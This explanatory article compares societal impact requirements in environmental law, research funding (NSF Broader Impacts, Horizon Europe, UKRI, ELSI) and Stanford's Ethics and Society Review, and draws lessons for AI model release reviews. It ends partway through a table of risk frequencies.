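# Requiring societal impact assessments in research funding and AI model release reviews

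## What an impact requirement is and where the idea came from

An impact requirement is a rule that requires an applicant, author or developer to address the societal effects of their work before anyone funds, publishes or releases it. Research funders have such rules, as do some scientific conferences, government agencies and AI companies. The rules can require anything from a paragraph in a grant application to a study with a dozen appendices, and they differ even more in what happens when the response is unsatisfactory.

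Suppose an AI company is about to release a frontier AI model, a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time. Training is finished, and the testers have put their results into a draft system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report tests, risks and safeguards. One page, headed "Effects on society", is still blank, and a senior manager has to fill it in and sign it before the launch.

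If the company's rules give the page any weight, what she writes could lead the company to limit the model to certain customers, hold back a feature, delay the launch, or open a channel for teachers or election officials to report problems. If the rules require only a signed page, the model will be released on Thursday whatever she writes. At the very least, she can record a concern so that outsiders know where to look. But the company has already spent the money and trained the model, so the page can't undo the choice to build this system instead of another one. It also can't bind a competitor or control what millions of users do next month.

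An impact statement is a short text in which an applicant or author describes expected societal effects, with no set method. An impact assessment is a structured inquiry into likely effects, with set questions and usually a record of mitigations (steps meant to reduce harm). Either one can be used only for disclosure or can serve as a gate, which is a review whose outcome can stop or delay funding, publication or release.

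A review is ex ante if it comes before the work is done or released, and ex post if it comes after people can observe the effects. These terms are hard to apply because most work passes through several steps. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) examined a rule that the AI conference NeurIPS introduced in 2020. They count intervening at submission as ex post because the research is over by then, even though the paper is not yet out. The manager's page is also hard to classify, because it comes before release but after nearly everything else.

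A safety case is more ambitious than either the page or the system card. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Its writer has to argue from a worrying test result to a conclusion, whereas the writer of a system card can just report the result.

### The five parts of a review

Five design choices largely determine what a review can accomplish, whether its subject is a grant proposal, a ski resort or a language model.

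| Part | Question | The manager's page |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What event starts the review? | A planned launch |
| Content | What must someone write? | One page, no set method |
| Assessor | Who judges it? | Perhaps nobody but the signatory |
| Decision rule | What can the judgement change? | Whatever company rules allow, possibly nothing |
| Follow-up | What does anyone check afterwards? | Nothing, unless someone has the job |

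Some frameworks have more than five parts. *Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) sets out a framework for judging algorithmic impact assessments, and Digital Government Hub's summary counts ten components in it, including legitimacy, public consultation and redress. The five-part version covers most of what those three do under the assessor and the decision rule. *Assembling Accountability* also points out a problem that any version has to address, which is that the impacts an assessor measures can diverge from the harms people suffer.

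*A relationship and not a thing (2022)* argues from environmental assessment that who answers to whom, and how, matters more than what the document has to contain. The history of the environmental impact statement gives that claim a good deal of support. People designing a requirement may still be tempted to put all their effort into content, because a form is easy to redesign.

### The environmental impact statement

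The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which the President signed on 1 January 1970, was the first federal statute to use the impact statement approach, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, an entry in the sourcebook of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). The act required the responsible official to produce a detailed statement on any proposed major federal action with significant effects on the human environment. The statement had to cover the action's environmental impact, the adverse effects that the agency could not avoid if it went ahead, the alternatives, the relation between short-term uses and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. Although it is called a statement, it is an impact assessment in the sense given above.

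The Supreme Court made clear how much the duty demands of an agency in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). A company wanted to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service had to write the impact statement because it decided whether to grant the permit. The statement had almost 150 pages and 12 appendices, and compared five levels of development, from none to 16 lifts serving 10,500 skiers at a time.

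The Forest Service expected 31 of the 75 native species it considered to decline within a decade if the project went ahead, and it expected the pine marten and the nesting goshawk to disappear from the site. It also expected wood smoke from new buildings in the valley to worsen air quality during temperature inversions. It estimated that the project could reduce the mule deer herd by 15 percent. The state's Department of Game, commenting on the draft, thought the loss could exceed half the herd, in an area with more than 30,000 deer.

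The Forest Service decided to issue a permit for a 16-lift resort anyway. Most of the remedies for the smoke and the harm to the deer, such as zoning and limits on wood stoves, were up to the county and the state, and so far they were only suggestions. Four organisations challenged the decision. A federal appeals court agreed with them that the agency needed a developed mitigation plan and had to analyse the worst case if it could not get adequate information about the deer.

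The Supreme Court unanimously reversed on both points. Justice Stevens wrote that the Act "does not mandate particular results, but simply prescribes the necessary process". The Forest Service could lawfully have decided that the skiing was worth the loss of the entire herd, as long as it had properly identified that loss first. The statement had to discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, but the Act did not require the agency to adopt any of it. The Court also accepted a newer regulation that replaced worst-case analysis with a summary of the credible evidence on foreseeable harms, in part because the old rule had overemphasised highly speculative harms.

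Stevens gave two reasons for requiring a process without dictating the result. An official who must write down the consequences is less likely to overlook them until it is too late, and publication gives the information to people who can act on it, such as a county government that still has time to change its zoning. He thought the procedures "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". He may well be right, but he argued this from the design of the statute and did not cite a count of changed decisions. None of the five statutory matters required an agency to check later whether its forecast about the deer had been accurate.

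The decision rule does have some force, because people harmed by an agency's action can sue. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, describe how an appeals court threw out the federal approval of an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah, in part because the Surface Transportation Board had not analysed the extra drilling at one end of the line or the refining at the other. Under the Act, a court can stop a project because its impact document is inadequate, but not because the document predicts harm.

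In May 2025 the Supreme Court made that requirement easier to meet. It reversed the railway decision 8–0, told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of their impact statements, and held that an agency need not examine separate projects outside its authority. The White House Council on Environmental Quality had already withdrawn the rules that harmonised reviews across the government, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final. Kranz and Perls point out that agencies may still look further than the minimum. The older precedents that call for a "hard look" at environmental effects also still stand.

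The railway dispute has a counterpart in AI, because most of a model's effects on society come from what customers and users do with it. If a reviewer is allowed to treat each use as someone else's project, an assessment of the model can count as complete while containing almost nothing about society.

### The genome project's alternative

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to map and sequence human DNA, paid other people to investigate its impact, whereas Congress had earlier put the duty to investigate on the agency that wanted to act. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, trace this funding to an October 1988 press conference, where James Watson, the project's first director at the US National Institutes of Health, announced that part of the budget would go to studying the project's impact on society. The share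 began at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991, and Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum in 1993.

The programme is called ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. Its early grants dealt with questions such as how to keep employers and insurers from discriminating on genetic grounds, and when doctors should begin to use a new genetic test. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which runs the programme, set aside $23.53 million for it in fiscal year 2023, according to the institute's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The institute has made more than 600 awards over 35 years.

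The set-aside lacked most of the five parts, however, so strictly speaking it was not an impact requirement. It did not require geneticists to write anything, and it did not make sequencing projects wait for an ethicist's findings. It did supply expertise, which a one-page statement by a busy engineer usually lacks.

The programme also had trouble with independence. In 1996 Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired its working group, resigned in protest, saying the genome centre had interfered with the group's budget and position statements. Francis Collins, then the centre's director, denied having prevented the group from expressing opinions but conceded that its autonomy was limited because it was not a free-standing commission. A 2003 advisory paper described the institute as a funder with no mandate to oversee policy. The programme rested on the assumption that setting aside a fixed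 share of the science budget is the best way to get well-informed policy, which Dolan and colleagues call "the ELSI hypothesis". They present much stronger evidence of the programme's contribution to scholarship than of its effect on policy.

Funding held within a host institution also depends on that institution. NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) reports that the institute had lost its communications staff, and that its advisers felt the institute had to tell researchers that ELSI work was still valued and funding was still available.

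Proposals for assessing AI have borrowed more from the environmental model. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) sets out a procedure for public agencies that buy automated decision systems. It begins with a review before purchase, followed by disclosure, public comment, a period for legal challenge and periodic renewal of the assessment. Renewal is a form of follow-up, which the five matters listed in the 1969 statute did not include.

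### Three purposes

People favour impact requirements for different reasons, and often do not say which. Some want to select work that benefits society, some want to prevent harm, and others mainly hope that authors will reflect on what they are doing. All three aims are reasonable, but each requires a different design.

A funder that wants to choose beneficial work has to compare proposals before it commits money, so it asks each applicant what good the project will do. Prunkl and colleagues observe that such criteria are worded in terms of public benefit and societal needs, which gives applicants little incentive to mention negative effects. A scientist who describes how others might misuse her results gives the panel reasons to fund someone else. Such a requirement may help a funder pick good projects but be of very little use for finding dangerous ones.

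Asking about harm directly does not necessarily fix this. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research council required nanoscience applicants to submit a register of risks, explicitly including environmental and societal ones. Very few applicants addressed environmental impacts, and none addressed future societal impacts. Most wrote about comparatively minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they had no guidance on methods and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did address larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This was one exercise in one field, but it suggests that applicants left out larger impacts at least partly because they didn't know how to assess them, a problem that rewording the question would not have solved.

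Preventing harm therefore requires an assessor who knows the field and does not depend on the project's success, a decision rule that allows refusal, and follow-up to catch what the forecast missed. Those features probably discourage reflection, because an author who knows that one candid paragraph could stop two years of work has good reason to write it defensively.

Reflection works better when the stakes are low and the author can still change the project. Prunkl and colleagues hope that regularly writing impact statements will, over time, lead researchers to steer their own agendas towards socially useful work, which doesn't require anyone to score the statements. But these statements are a weak safeguard because researchers are judging their own projects. Prunkl and colleagues warn that a statement that omits or understates risks can give both writers and readers a false sense of security.

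The manager with the blank page can do little to serve two of these purposes. The company chose what to build long ago, and the people whose reflection might have changed the model are the researchers who trained it, not the executive who signs on Wednesday night. Preventing harm, the remaining purpose, would require someone other than the author to assess the page, someone to keep watching after Thursday, and a rule that stops the launch if an answer is bad enough. The Supreme Court declined to find that kind of rule in the 1969 Act.

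## Impact criteria in grant review

Grant review is a good place to look for cases where questions about societal impact affect decisions. Funders read proposals before the work begins, when applicants can still change their plans. They already ask outside experts for their opinions, and they can refuse to fund a project.

The best-known example is the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which judges every proposal on Intellectual Merit, its potential to advance knowledge, and Broader Impacts, its potential to benefit society. The European Union's research programme gives impact a numerical score. The UK research councils required a separate document about impact for eleven years before dropping the requirement.

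### The NSF's second criterion

NSF had one review criterion in 1951, eleven by 1974 and four by 1981, according to a timeline in the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026). Between 1995 and 1997, a joint task force of the agency and the Board, which sets NSF policy, reduced the list to the present two. Richards reports in *Merit Review Under Review* that the 1997 wording came with eight examples of broader impact, including the societal benefits of the findings and the promotion of teaching and training.

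Applicants for NSF funding must discuss Broader Impacts in a separate statement in both the project summary and the project description. Two years after introducing the criterion, NSF (1999) was still urging applicants and reviewers to consider it. Later, in *Broader Impacts Must Be Addressed in Project Summary and Project Description*, NSF announced that it had begun returning proposals without review if they did not separately address its two criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. An applicant can still meet this requirement by writing almost anything under the right heading.

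Congress gave the criterion more definite content in the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010. UC Davis lists seven goals that NSF has emphasised since then:

- economic competitiveness
- the health and welfare of the American public
- national defence
- partnerships between universities and industry
- a stronger scientific workforce, through better school and undergraduate teaching
- public scientific literacy and engagement
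- wider participation in science by women and underrepresented groups

All seven are benefits, so an applicant could cover the whole list without mentioning anything that might go wrong. This fits what Prunkl and colleagues observed about funding criteria in general.

An applicant doesn't have to show that the research itself will help anyone. According to the University of Utah's *Broader Impacts*, the benefit can come from the research, as when better statistics improve predictions of severe weather, or from activities connected with the project. A mathematician whose theorem may have no use for fifty years can instead offer a summer school for teachers as the benefit. This flexibility probably allows one rule to cover all of science, but it also lets a proposal do well on Broader Impacts when nobody has thought about what the research may do to society. Under the same standard, an AI company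 could fill its page on societal effects by describing a free coding course for teenagers.

The assessors are mostly scientists. Outside reviewers write individual reviews and often meet as a panel, and then a program officer, a member of NSF's scientific staff, recommends funding or rejecting the proposal. According to AERA's *NSF Seeks Input on Merit Review Principles, Comments Due September 20*, NSF gives reviewers three principles, the two criteria, and five elements for assessing each criterion. The elements cover the potential benefit, the originality of the idea, the soundness of the plan (including how to tell whether it worked), the team's qualifications, and the available resources. Reviewers are therefore supposed to examine a plan for a summer school about as strictly as a plan for an experiment.

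The decision rule is much vaguer. Both criteria must get full consideration, and NSF states that each is "necessary but neither, by itself, is sufficient", but it sets no fixed weights. Suppose a program officer can fund only one of two remaining proposals. One has brilliant physics and a routine plan for school visits, and the other has solid physics that could improve flood warnings. The rule would exclude a proposal with nothing to offer on one criterion, but both of these offer something on each. The officer could give Broader Impacts 5 percent or 50 percent of the weight and still comply.

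NSF follows up mainly when a researcher applies for more funding. Richards notes that applicants have to describe how their previous studies moved towards the outcomes they hoped for. This gives NSF some information about whether researchers achieved what they promised, but only from people who apply again, and they write the account themselves. The Board listed "consistent metrics to evaluate, track, and report outcomes" among the things to improve, so it evidently did not think NSF had them.

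### What NSF's staff report

The National Science Board and NSF set up a commission on merit review in 2022, which published its report, *Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (NSB-2025-23), on 17 December 2025. The report's most useful evidence on Broader Impacts comes from a survey of NSF staff. Of the respondents, 61 percent reported putting more weight on Intellectual Merit, 34 percent reported weighing both criteria equally, and 5 percent reported putting more weight on Broader Impacts. Ninety-six percent thought it was clear how to assess a proposal's Intellectual Merit, while 53 percent thought so of Broader Impacts.

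The samples were small. The Board's slides give sizes of 204 and 232 without matching either number to a chart. Even if the respondents were a random sample of the staff, percentages near 50 could be off by six or seven points either way, so it is uncertain whether most NSF staff find Broader Impacts clear to assess. Even with an error of that size, a majority would still favour Intellectual Merit, and the gap between 96 and 53 percent is far too big to be due to chance.

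These are also staff self-reports. But official policy requires full consideration of both criteria, so a staff member who wanted to look good would presumably claim to weigh them equally. That makes the 61 percent a bit more believable.

The Board says reviewers favour Intellectual Merit because people have trouble interpreting and applying Broader Impacts, which often makes it seem secondary. This makes sense, since a reviewer who trusts her judgement of the physics but doubts her judgement of a proposed summer school has good reason to rely more on the physics. But she may also just care more about physics, because it is what she trained in. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and they call for different remedies. If reviewers have trouble judging Broader Impacts, it would help to have clearer definitions, or reviewers who know something about education or public health.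 If they care less about it, the criterion will probably stay secondary until someone gives it a fixed weight.

Giving societal impact less weight than scientific merit may be reasonable. The Association of Science and Technology Centers argues that NSF is forgoing public benefit by not fully considering the impact criterion, but it also concedes that NSF's great successes, such as its part in the early internet, have often been a by-product of excellent research. If most large benefits arise this way, a program officer who picks the best science may do more for society than one who picks the best impact statement. The case for giving impact more weight depends on reviewers being able to predict which projects will help society, and nearly half of the staff surveyed did not find it clear how to judge that.

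A better test of the criterion would be to sort a large number of proposals by the kind of impact they offer and compare those NSF funded with those it declined. Staff can sincerely report giving Broader Impacts a third of the weight even if the criterion decides almost no cases, for instance because nearly every applicant offers the same sort of outreach. A survey of attitudes would not detect this. *A Review of Funder Instructions and Grant Reviewer Practices* examines how reviewers at other funders assess merit and impact, and attributes part of the variation in their scores to errors and oversights. Like a survey, it provides evidence about how reviewers judge proposals but does not show which impacts win grants.

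The Board decided that the two criteria were appropriate and should stay. It made six recommendations, none of which sets a weight for either criterion. The first is to "pursue renaming" Broader Impacts as "Societal Benefits". The others include refining both definitions, bringing in reviewers from more sectors and regions, and being more open about how the agency builds its portfolio of awards. The Board's proposed policy would also require a full, documented review of both criteria.

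The new name would probably be clearer to applicants, but it would also remove the last hint that they might discuss harm, because "benefit," unlike "impact," covers only good effects.

### Changing what counts

Before the Board reported, NSF had changed what counts as a broader impact without rewriting the criterion. On 18 April 2025 its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, issued a statement of priorities. According to the University of Minnesota's *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities* (2025), NSF would keep using both criteria and would still support broader participation in science, as long as the activities created opportunities for all Americans and did not exclude people based on protected characteristics. AERA's *National Science Foundation Issues Statement on Priorities, Cancels Chunk of Ongoing Grants* (2025) reports that Panchanathan also said such efforts should not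 favour some groups at the expense of others.

The statement went further for research projects. Projects whose impact is limited to subgroups defined by protected characteristics "do not effectuate NSF priorities", according to a line quoted in the University of Houston's *NSF Past Updates* (2025). NSF also began terminating awards that it considered out of line with its priorities. Its guidance pointed applicants to six of the seven areas in the 2010 Act, according to Portland State University's *Updates from the National Science Foundation* (2025). UC Davis identifies the seventh, on women and underrepresented groups, as the one the update affected most.

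Before April 2025, an applicant planning a summer laboratory placement for young women would have been addressing a goal that Congress had explicitly listed. Afterwards, she would have been wise to open the placement to everyone and advertise it widely, even though the statute had not changed. A news brief from the American Institute of Physics notes that the law requires the impact criterion and that the criterion includes diversity objectives.

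Some of this is unavoidable, because somebody has to decide what "benefit to society" means, and a government with different views will want a different meaning. But an impact criterion with no fixed weight and a long list of goals is very easy to redirect, and some researchers learned of the new meaning when the grants they had already won were terminated.

### Fewer reviews

NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a staff memorandum of 1 December, then lowered the minimum number of reviews, or reviewers, for proposals that need external review from the three required by the agency's manual to two. It also dropped the requirement that program officers justify exceptions in writing. The memorandum explains that NSF had fewer employees and a large backlog after a 43-day government shutdown, and had to commit its 2026 budget by the end of September.

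It also allowed a program officer to replace one of the two outside reviews with an internal review by NSF staff, in "rare circumstances" where the agency could not get both. The formal rule, in NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), took effect on 8 December and is looser. NSF explains in introducing the change that one review can be internal, but the sentence it inserted into the guide requires "at least two reviewers, which can be conducted internally by NSF staff". A program officer could read that as allowing both reviews to be internal.

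Other changes in the memorandum may matter as much to Broader Impacts as the number of reviews. Program officers can now recommend an award without a panel discussion if the individual reviews support it, and panellists can no longer ask to discuss a proposal that the officer has set aside. Most panel summaries should be three to five sentences long and need not comment on the individual criteria. *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, from the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), points out that this may conflict with the Board's wish for more detailed reviews, particularly on broader impacts. COSSA's members have a stake in the matter, but the conflict seems real.

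Losing a reviewer probably weakens the assessment of Broader Impacts more than that of Intellectual Merit. Two physicists will usually know enough to judge a physics experiment, but it is a matter of luck whether either can also evaluate a teacher-training scheme, and a third reviewer made it more likely that someone could. The changes also give program officers more discretion, and NSF's staff mostly report favouring Intellectual Merit. None of this shows that decisions have got worse. NSF argues that its officers have the expertise to make many of these decisions without the usual three reviews, which is likely true for clearly weak or clearly excellent proposals.

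### What has come of the Board's report

As far as the criteria go, very little of the Board's report had become policy by late 2026. The December notice contains sixteen revisions, on topics including drones and research misconduct, and none alters either criterion. A second supplement took effect in January 2026. According to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update*, it deals with public access to research results.

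When the report came out, NSF (2025) announced that the Board would work with the agency's leaders over the coming year to carry out the recommendations. FASEB's *Washington Update* (2026) reports that an NSF official confirmed the report would inform the agency's reform of merit review. Slides that the National Science Board (2026) used in April still listed renaming the criterion first. That same month, the American Society of Civil Engineers protested a reported decision to dismiss the Board (*New statement from the American Society of Civil Engineers*, 2026). The recommendations would presumably be harder to carry out without the members who wrote them.

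NSF is replacing the guide that contains its grant rules. NSF (2026) invited comments on a draft between 24 June and 24 August and planned another comment period of 30 days before issuing the final text in early to mid fiscal year 2027. The draft is based on one from December 2024, a year before the Board's report, so NSF would have to add the new name and definitions.

The agency's leadership seems to want something rather different from what the Board wants. Stone (2026), who was performing the duties of the director, described separate funding programmes for separate purposes in a letter of 10 September, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*. Programmes driven by researchers' own ideas would pursue scientific progress "without regard to practical application or ancillary objectives", and dedicated programmes would train the scientific workforce.

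There is a good argument for keeping ancillary objectives out of research grants. If NSF wants summer schools, it can fund people who are good at running them and let mathematicians do their research. But every proposal still has to address Broader Impacts, and many applicants do so through teaching and outreach, which sound a lot like ancillary objectives. Stone's letter leaves open how a reviewer should reconcile its position with that requirement.

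In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed an even larger change, which would give political appointees approval power over federal grants and let agencies end active grants whenever their priorities change. On 17 November, van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF had put on hold its plan to align its rules with the proposal. Under such a rule, appointees rather than scientists could judge what benefits society, and they could keep doing so after the award.

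### Horizon Europe puts a number on impact

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, makes the weight of impact explicit by scoring it separately. Evaluators give each proposal up to 5 points each for excellence, impact and quality of implementation. On a European Commission evaluation form for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which fund researchers' training and mobility, a 4 means the proposal addresses the criterion very well but has a small number of shortcomings, and a 5 means any shortcomings are minor.

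The scores then do two jobs. Thresholds determine whether a proposal is eligible for money at all, and weights affect only the ranking of the proposals that pass. The difference matters more than it may seem. Suppose a call multiplies the impact score by 1.5 when it ranks proposals, as Horizon Europe has done for innovation actions, its grants for work close to the market. Two invented proposals compete for the last grant:

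| | Excellence | Impact | Implementation | Plain sum | Sum with impact × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 13.5 | 15.25 |
| Proposal B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 15.5 |

Proposal A's unweighted total is half a point higher than Proposal B's. Weighting the impact score adds 2.5 points to B and only 1.75 to A, so B wins by a quarter of a point. Any weight above 4/3 would put B ahead. An NSF program officer faces the same choice between a better scientific proposal and a more useful one, but she has to decide in her head how much usefulness counts against scientific quality, and applicants never learn what she decided.

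A threshold works differently, because a high score on another criterion can't make up for missing it. In the first stage of a two-stage call, evaluators using the Commission's form score only excellence and impact, and a proposal needs at least 4 on each. Despite its perfect score for excellence, Proposal A would be rejected for its 3.5 on impact before anyone had read its plan for implementation.

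The difference between weights and thresholds matters for AI release reviews. If a review uses only weights, a model can pass despite a poor score on societal harm if it is useful enough. A threshold for harm would prevent this, but the Commission's threshold applies to expected benefit, so a company would have to write a new one.

The number also makes the judgement look more exact than it is. A quarter of a point separates the two proposals, and a small change in one evaluator's mood could close that gap. For most calls under the 2026–27 work programme, the Commission has removed the "likely scale and significance" of a project's contributions from the impact criterion. The UK Research Office (UKRO), which advises British institutions on European funding, explains the change in its *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy*. Size is probably the hardest thing to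 estimate about a future impact, so the scores may well now better reflect what evaluators can judge. But a high impact score in those calls is no longer supposed to reflect how large the impact will be.

### Pathways to Impact

The UK research councils took a third approach by requiring a separate plan, called "Pathways to Impact", which they introduced in 2009. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, applicants attached two pages on how they would engage with potential users of the research outside universities and help bring about change. They also wrote an Impact Summary of up to 4,000 characters on who might benefit and how.

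UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that brings the councils together, dropped both documents for applications from 1 March 2020. Its executive committee had agreed to this in December 2019 as part of a drive to cut bureaucracy, according to an internal memo reported in Research Professional News' *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact and Summary Impact statement*. In an announcement carried by *Pathways to Impact*, from the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), one of the councils, UKRI said that the impact agenda "remains vital".

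Another reason the government gave was that the old requirement made applicants "precisely forecast the long-term benefits" of projects with unpredictable results. A commentator in Research Professional News' *The Government wants to make applications easier* did not recognise that description, and was mostly right. The two-page attachment required a plan, and a researcher can plan to meet farmers every spring without knowing whether they will ever use her results. Applicants did have to say in the Impact Summary who would benefit, which is a forecast, but not a precise one. The complaint about bureaucracy is more convincing, since every applicant had to write these pages, including those who were not funded.

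Few people seem to have defended the Pathways to Impact documents themselves. The University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean* reports that applicants often left them until the end and found them difficult to get right, and that they were generally perceived not to affect funding decisions. The Institute of Development Studies (IDS) reports that many academics saw them as a tick-box exercise, and that applicants too often wasted the chance to think about how to work with people outside universities. IDS also objected to their underlying idea that impact comes from single projects and star researchers. These are impressions from people who work with applicants, and neither piece compares funding decisions made with and without the documents. But if applicants thought the documents made no difference, that belief alone would explain why many were poorly written.

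After UKRI removed Pathways to Impact from grant applications, the University of Cambridge (2020) told its researchers that impact was still among the assessment criteria. They should now cover it in the Case for Support, the main description of the project, but the page limit would not increase. They could still ask for money for impact activities if they justified the cost. The online form was not updated immediately, and the University of Northampton's *UKRI Remove Pathways to Impact* told applicants to enter "N/A" if the old boxes appeared.

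One advantage of the new arrangement is that an applicant who builds the farmers into the study's design can explain this alongside the science, and assessors read the two together. But impact and methods now compete for the same space, so applicants who suspect that assessors care more about methods have an incentive to cut what they say about impact. A company that moved its page on societal impact into a longer safety document would create the same incentive, unless it reserved space for the subject or made someone responsible for judging it.

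After moving to scrap its Pathways to Impact requirement, UKRI opened a consultation in January 2022 on the role of impact in grant proposals, aiming to produce a reference guide for applicants, according to Research Professional News' *Consultation follows controversial move to scrap Pathways to Impact requirement* (2022).

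## Ethics review as a condition of research funding

Stanford University withholds funding from some of its researchers until they describe what harm their work might do, whereas the impact criteria at NSF, in Horizon Europe and at the UK research councils concern the good a project might do. Stanford's requirement is part of the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which a group at the university set up in 2020. The ESR's main partner is the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which gives grants for AI research to Stanford faculty.

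US universities have Institutional Review Boards (IRBs), committees that approve research on human subjects. But under a federal rule quoted in Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Much AI research involves no human subjects, so it never reaches an IRB. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the bioethicist David Magnus, who helped found the Ethics and Society Review, describes a team developing wearable robotic devices. The team had thoroughly addressed the risks to the people testing the devices, but had not considered the privacy problems likely to arise once people wore them outside the laboratory.

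### How the Stanford review works

Applicants submit a statement, usually one page, with the grant proposal. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the instructions for writing it, suggests covering each risk in three parts: a description of the risk, a principle that researchers in the field should follow to reduce it, and a commitment that builds the principle into the project's design. One of its examples is an algorithm that senses what people are doing, which an employer or an authoritarian government might use for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control, and the commitment is to run the algorithm and keep the data on the user's own device.

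The third part makes the page more useful than most impact statements. A promise to keep data on the device affects what the engineers build, unlike a general statement that privacy is important, and someone could later check whether they kept it.

HAI then judges the proposals on their merits and forwards only the ones it wants to fund. An ESR panel reads each of these with its statement. The 2021–22 panel had two staff members and seven faculty members from fields including sociology, philosophy, history and computer science. Over one to two weeks, the panel can raise new risks, ask for details, or suggest collaborators and further safeguards. The researchers reply in writing, and their replies, with any new commitments, become addenda to the statement. After this exchange, the ESR sends HAI a recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

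Stanford HAI (2024), in a submission to NSF, gives an example of such an exchange. A team wants to build a tool that helps doctors make decisions, recognises that doctors may rely on it too much, and promises to follow the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" their judgement. The panel might answer that the principle is not enough by itself and ask how the tool's design would put it into practice. It might also point out that overreliance could do the most harm to patients with complicated conditions, who need more of a doctor's attention.

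If the panel and the researchers can't agree, HAI's executive leadership decides. The instructions describe the ESR as "a coach, not a reviewer", while Michael Bernstein, the computer scientist who helped found it, calls it a gate to funding. Both descriptions are fair. Researchers have to go through the process to receive funding, so it reaches people who would never have volunteered, but the panel's main power is to keep asking questions.

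The order of merit review and ethics review probably matters a good deal. An NSF applicant has good reason not to mention how the research could be misused. At Stanford, HAI selects projects on merit before the panel reads about their risks, so disclosing those risks should hurt an applicant's chances less.

That protection may now be weaker. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals with a deadline of 18 August 2026, still requires the one-page statement but also lists the ESR's recommendations among its selection criteria. HAI expects to make about 25 awards of up to $75,000. Applicants could conclude that a frank statement might lose them the grant, even if HAI uses the recommendations only to decide when to release funds.

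### What the first year showed

Six of the people behind the ESR evaluated its first year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in December 2021. The ESR had reviewed 41 proposals and, according to The Stanford Daily, asked 16 of the teams (39 percent) for a further exchange. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to include a diverse range of affected people in the research plan, dual use (the possibility that someone will use a useful result to cause harm), and unrepresentative data.

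The evaluators also surveyed and interviewed researchers. All the respondents were willing to submit future projects to the ESR (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 100 percent), and 58 percent felt it had influenced the design of their project (37 to 77 percent). These intervals are consistent with about 26 respondents, 15 of whom reported an influence. If the evaluators invited one researcher from each of the 41 projects, the response rate was about 63 percent.

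Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape and was surprised that such a light process had improved over half the projects. The interval is also compatible with a true figure of 40 percent, so "over half" slightly overstates the evidence. Even 40 percent would be a lot for a process that required one page and a couple of weeks of correspondence.

The Stanford Daily separately reports that 67 percent of the researchers whom the panel questioned further reported an influence on their design. Some of the 16 researchers in this group presumably didn't answer, because 10 of 16 would be 63 percent and 11 would be 69. If there were 26 answers in total, between 45 and 57 percent of the researchers who wrote a statement but got no further questions must have reported an influence. The numbers are far too small to compare the two groups properly, but they suggest that writing the statement accounted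 for much of the effect and that the panel's questions added less than one might expect.

All of this depends on the researchers' own accounts. They can report whether they remember changing something, which is useful and hard for an outsider to find out. But a researcher who added a paragraph on bias and one who abandoned a dangerous dataset might both say that the review influenced their design. Neither can say for certain what she would have done without the review. Some would have thought of the same problem six months later, or had a colleague point it out.

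The respondents also had reasons to answer favorably, since HAI had funded their projects and they might apply again. Their willingness to repeat the review is weak evidence of approval if another grant requires it, although The Stanford Daily reports that all 16 of the teams that were asked for more would go through the process voluntarily. The evaluators had also designed the process they were judging. The answers may still have been sincere, but these limitations make the survey better evidence that researchers tolerate the ESR than that it reduces harm.

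A stronger test would not be hard to design. The ESR keeps the original statements and the addenda, so readers who did not know which version came first could judge which protected people better. Someone could then count how many commitments the researchers had kept in the finished projects. To measure the review's own effect, HAI could require only a statement, with no panel review, from a randomly chosen half of one year's low-risk projects. It would still take years to learn whether any of this affected people outside the university, and many of the projects would never leave the laboratory.

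### Five years of reviews

By November 2024 the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, representing over $67 million in research funding. Staff now code every proposal and the panel's comments on it by subject, by the risks raised and by the proposed mitigations. Stanford HAI reports how often the main risks came up in HAI projects:

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
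| Bias | 80% |
| Misuse by motivated people | 61% |
| Worsening of existing inequities | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors or malfunctions in the tool | 34% |
| Exclusion of affected communities | 26% |
| Mistakes by users | 23% |

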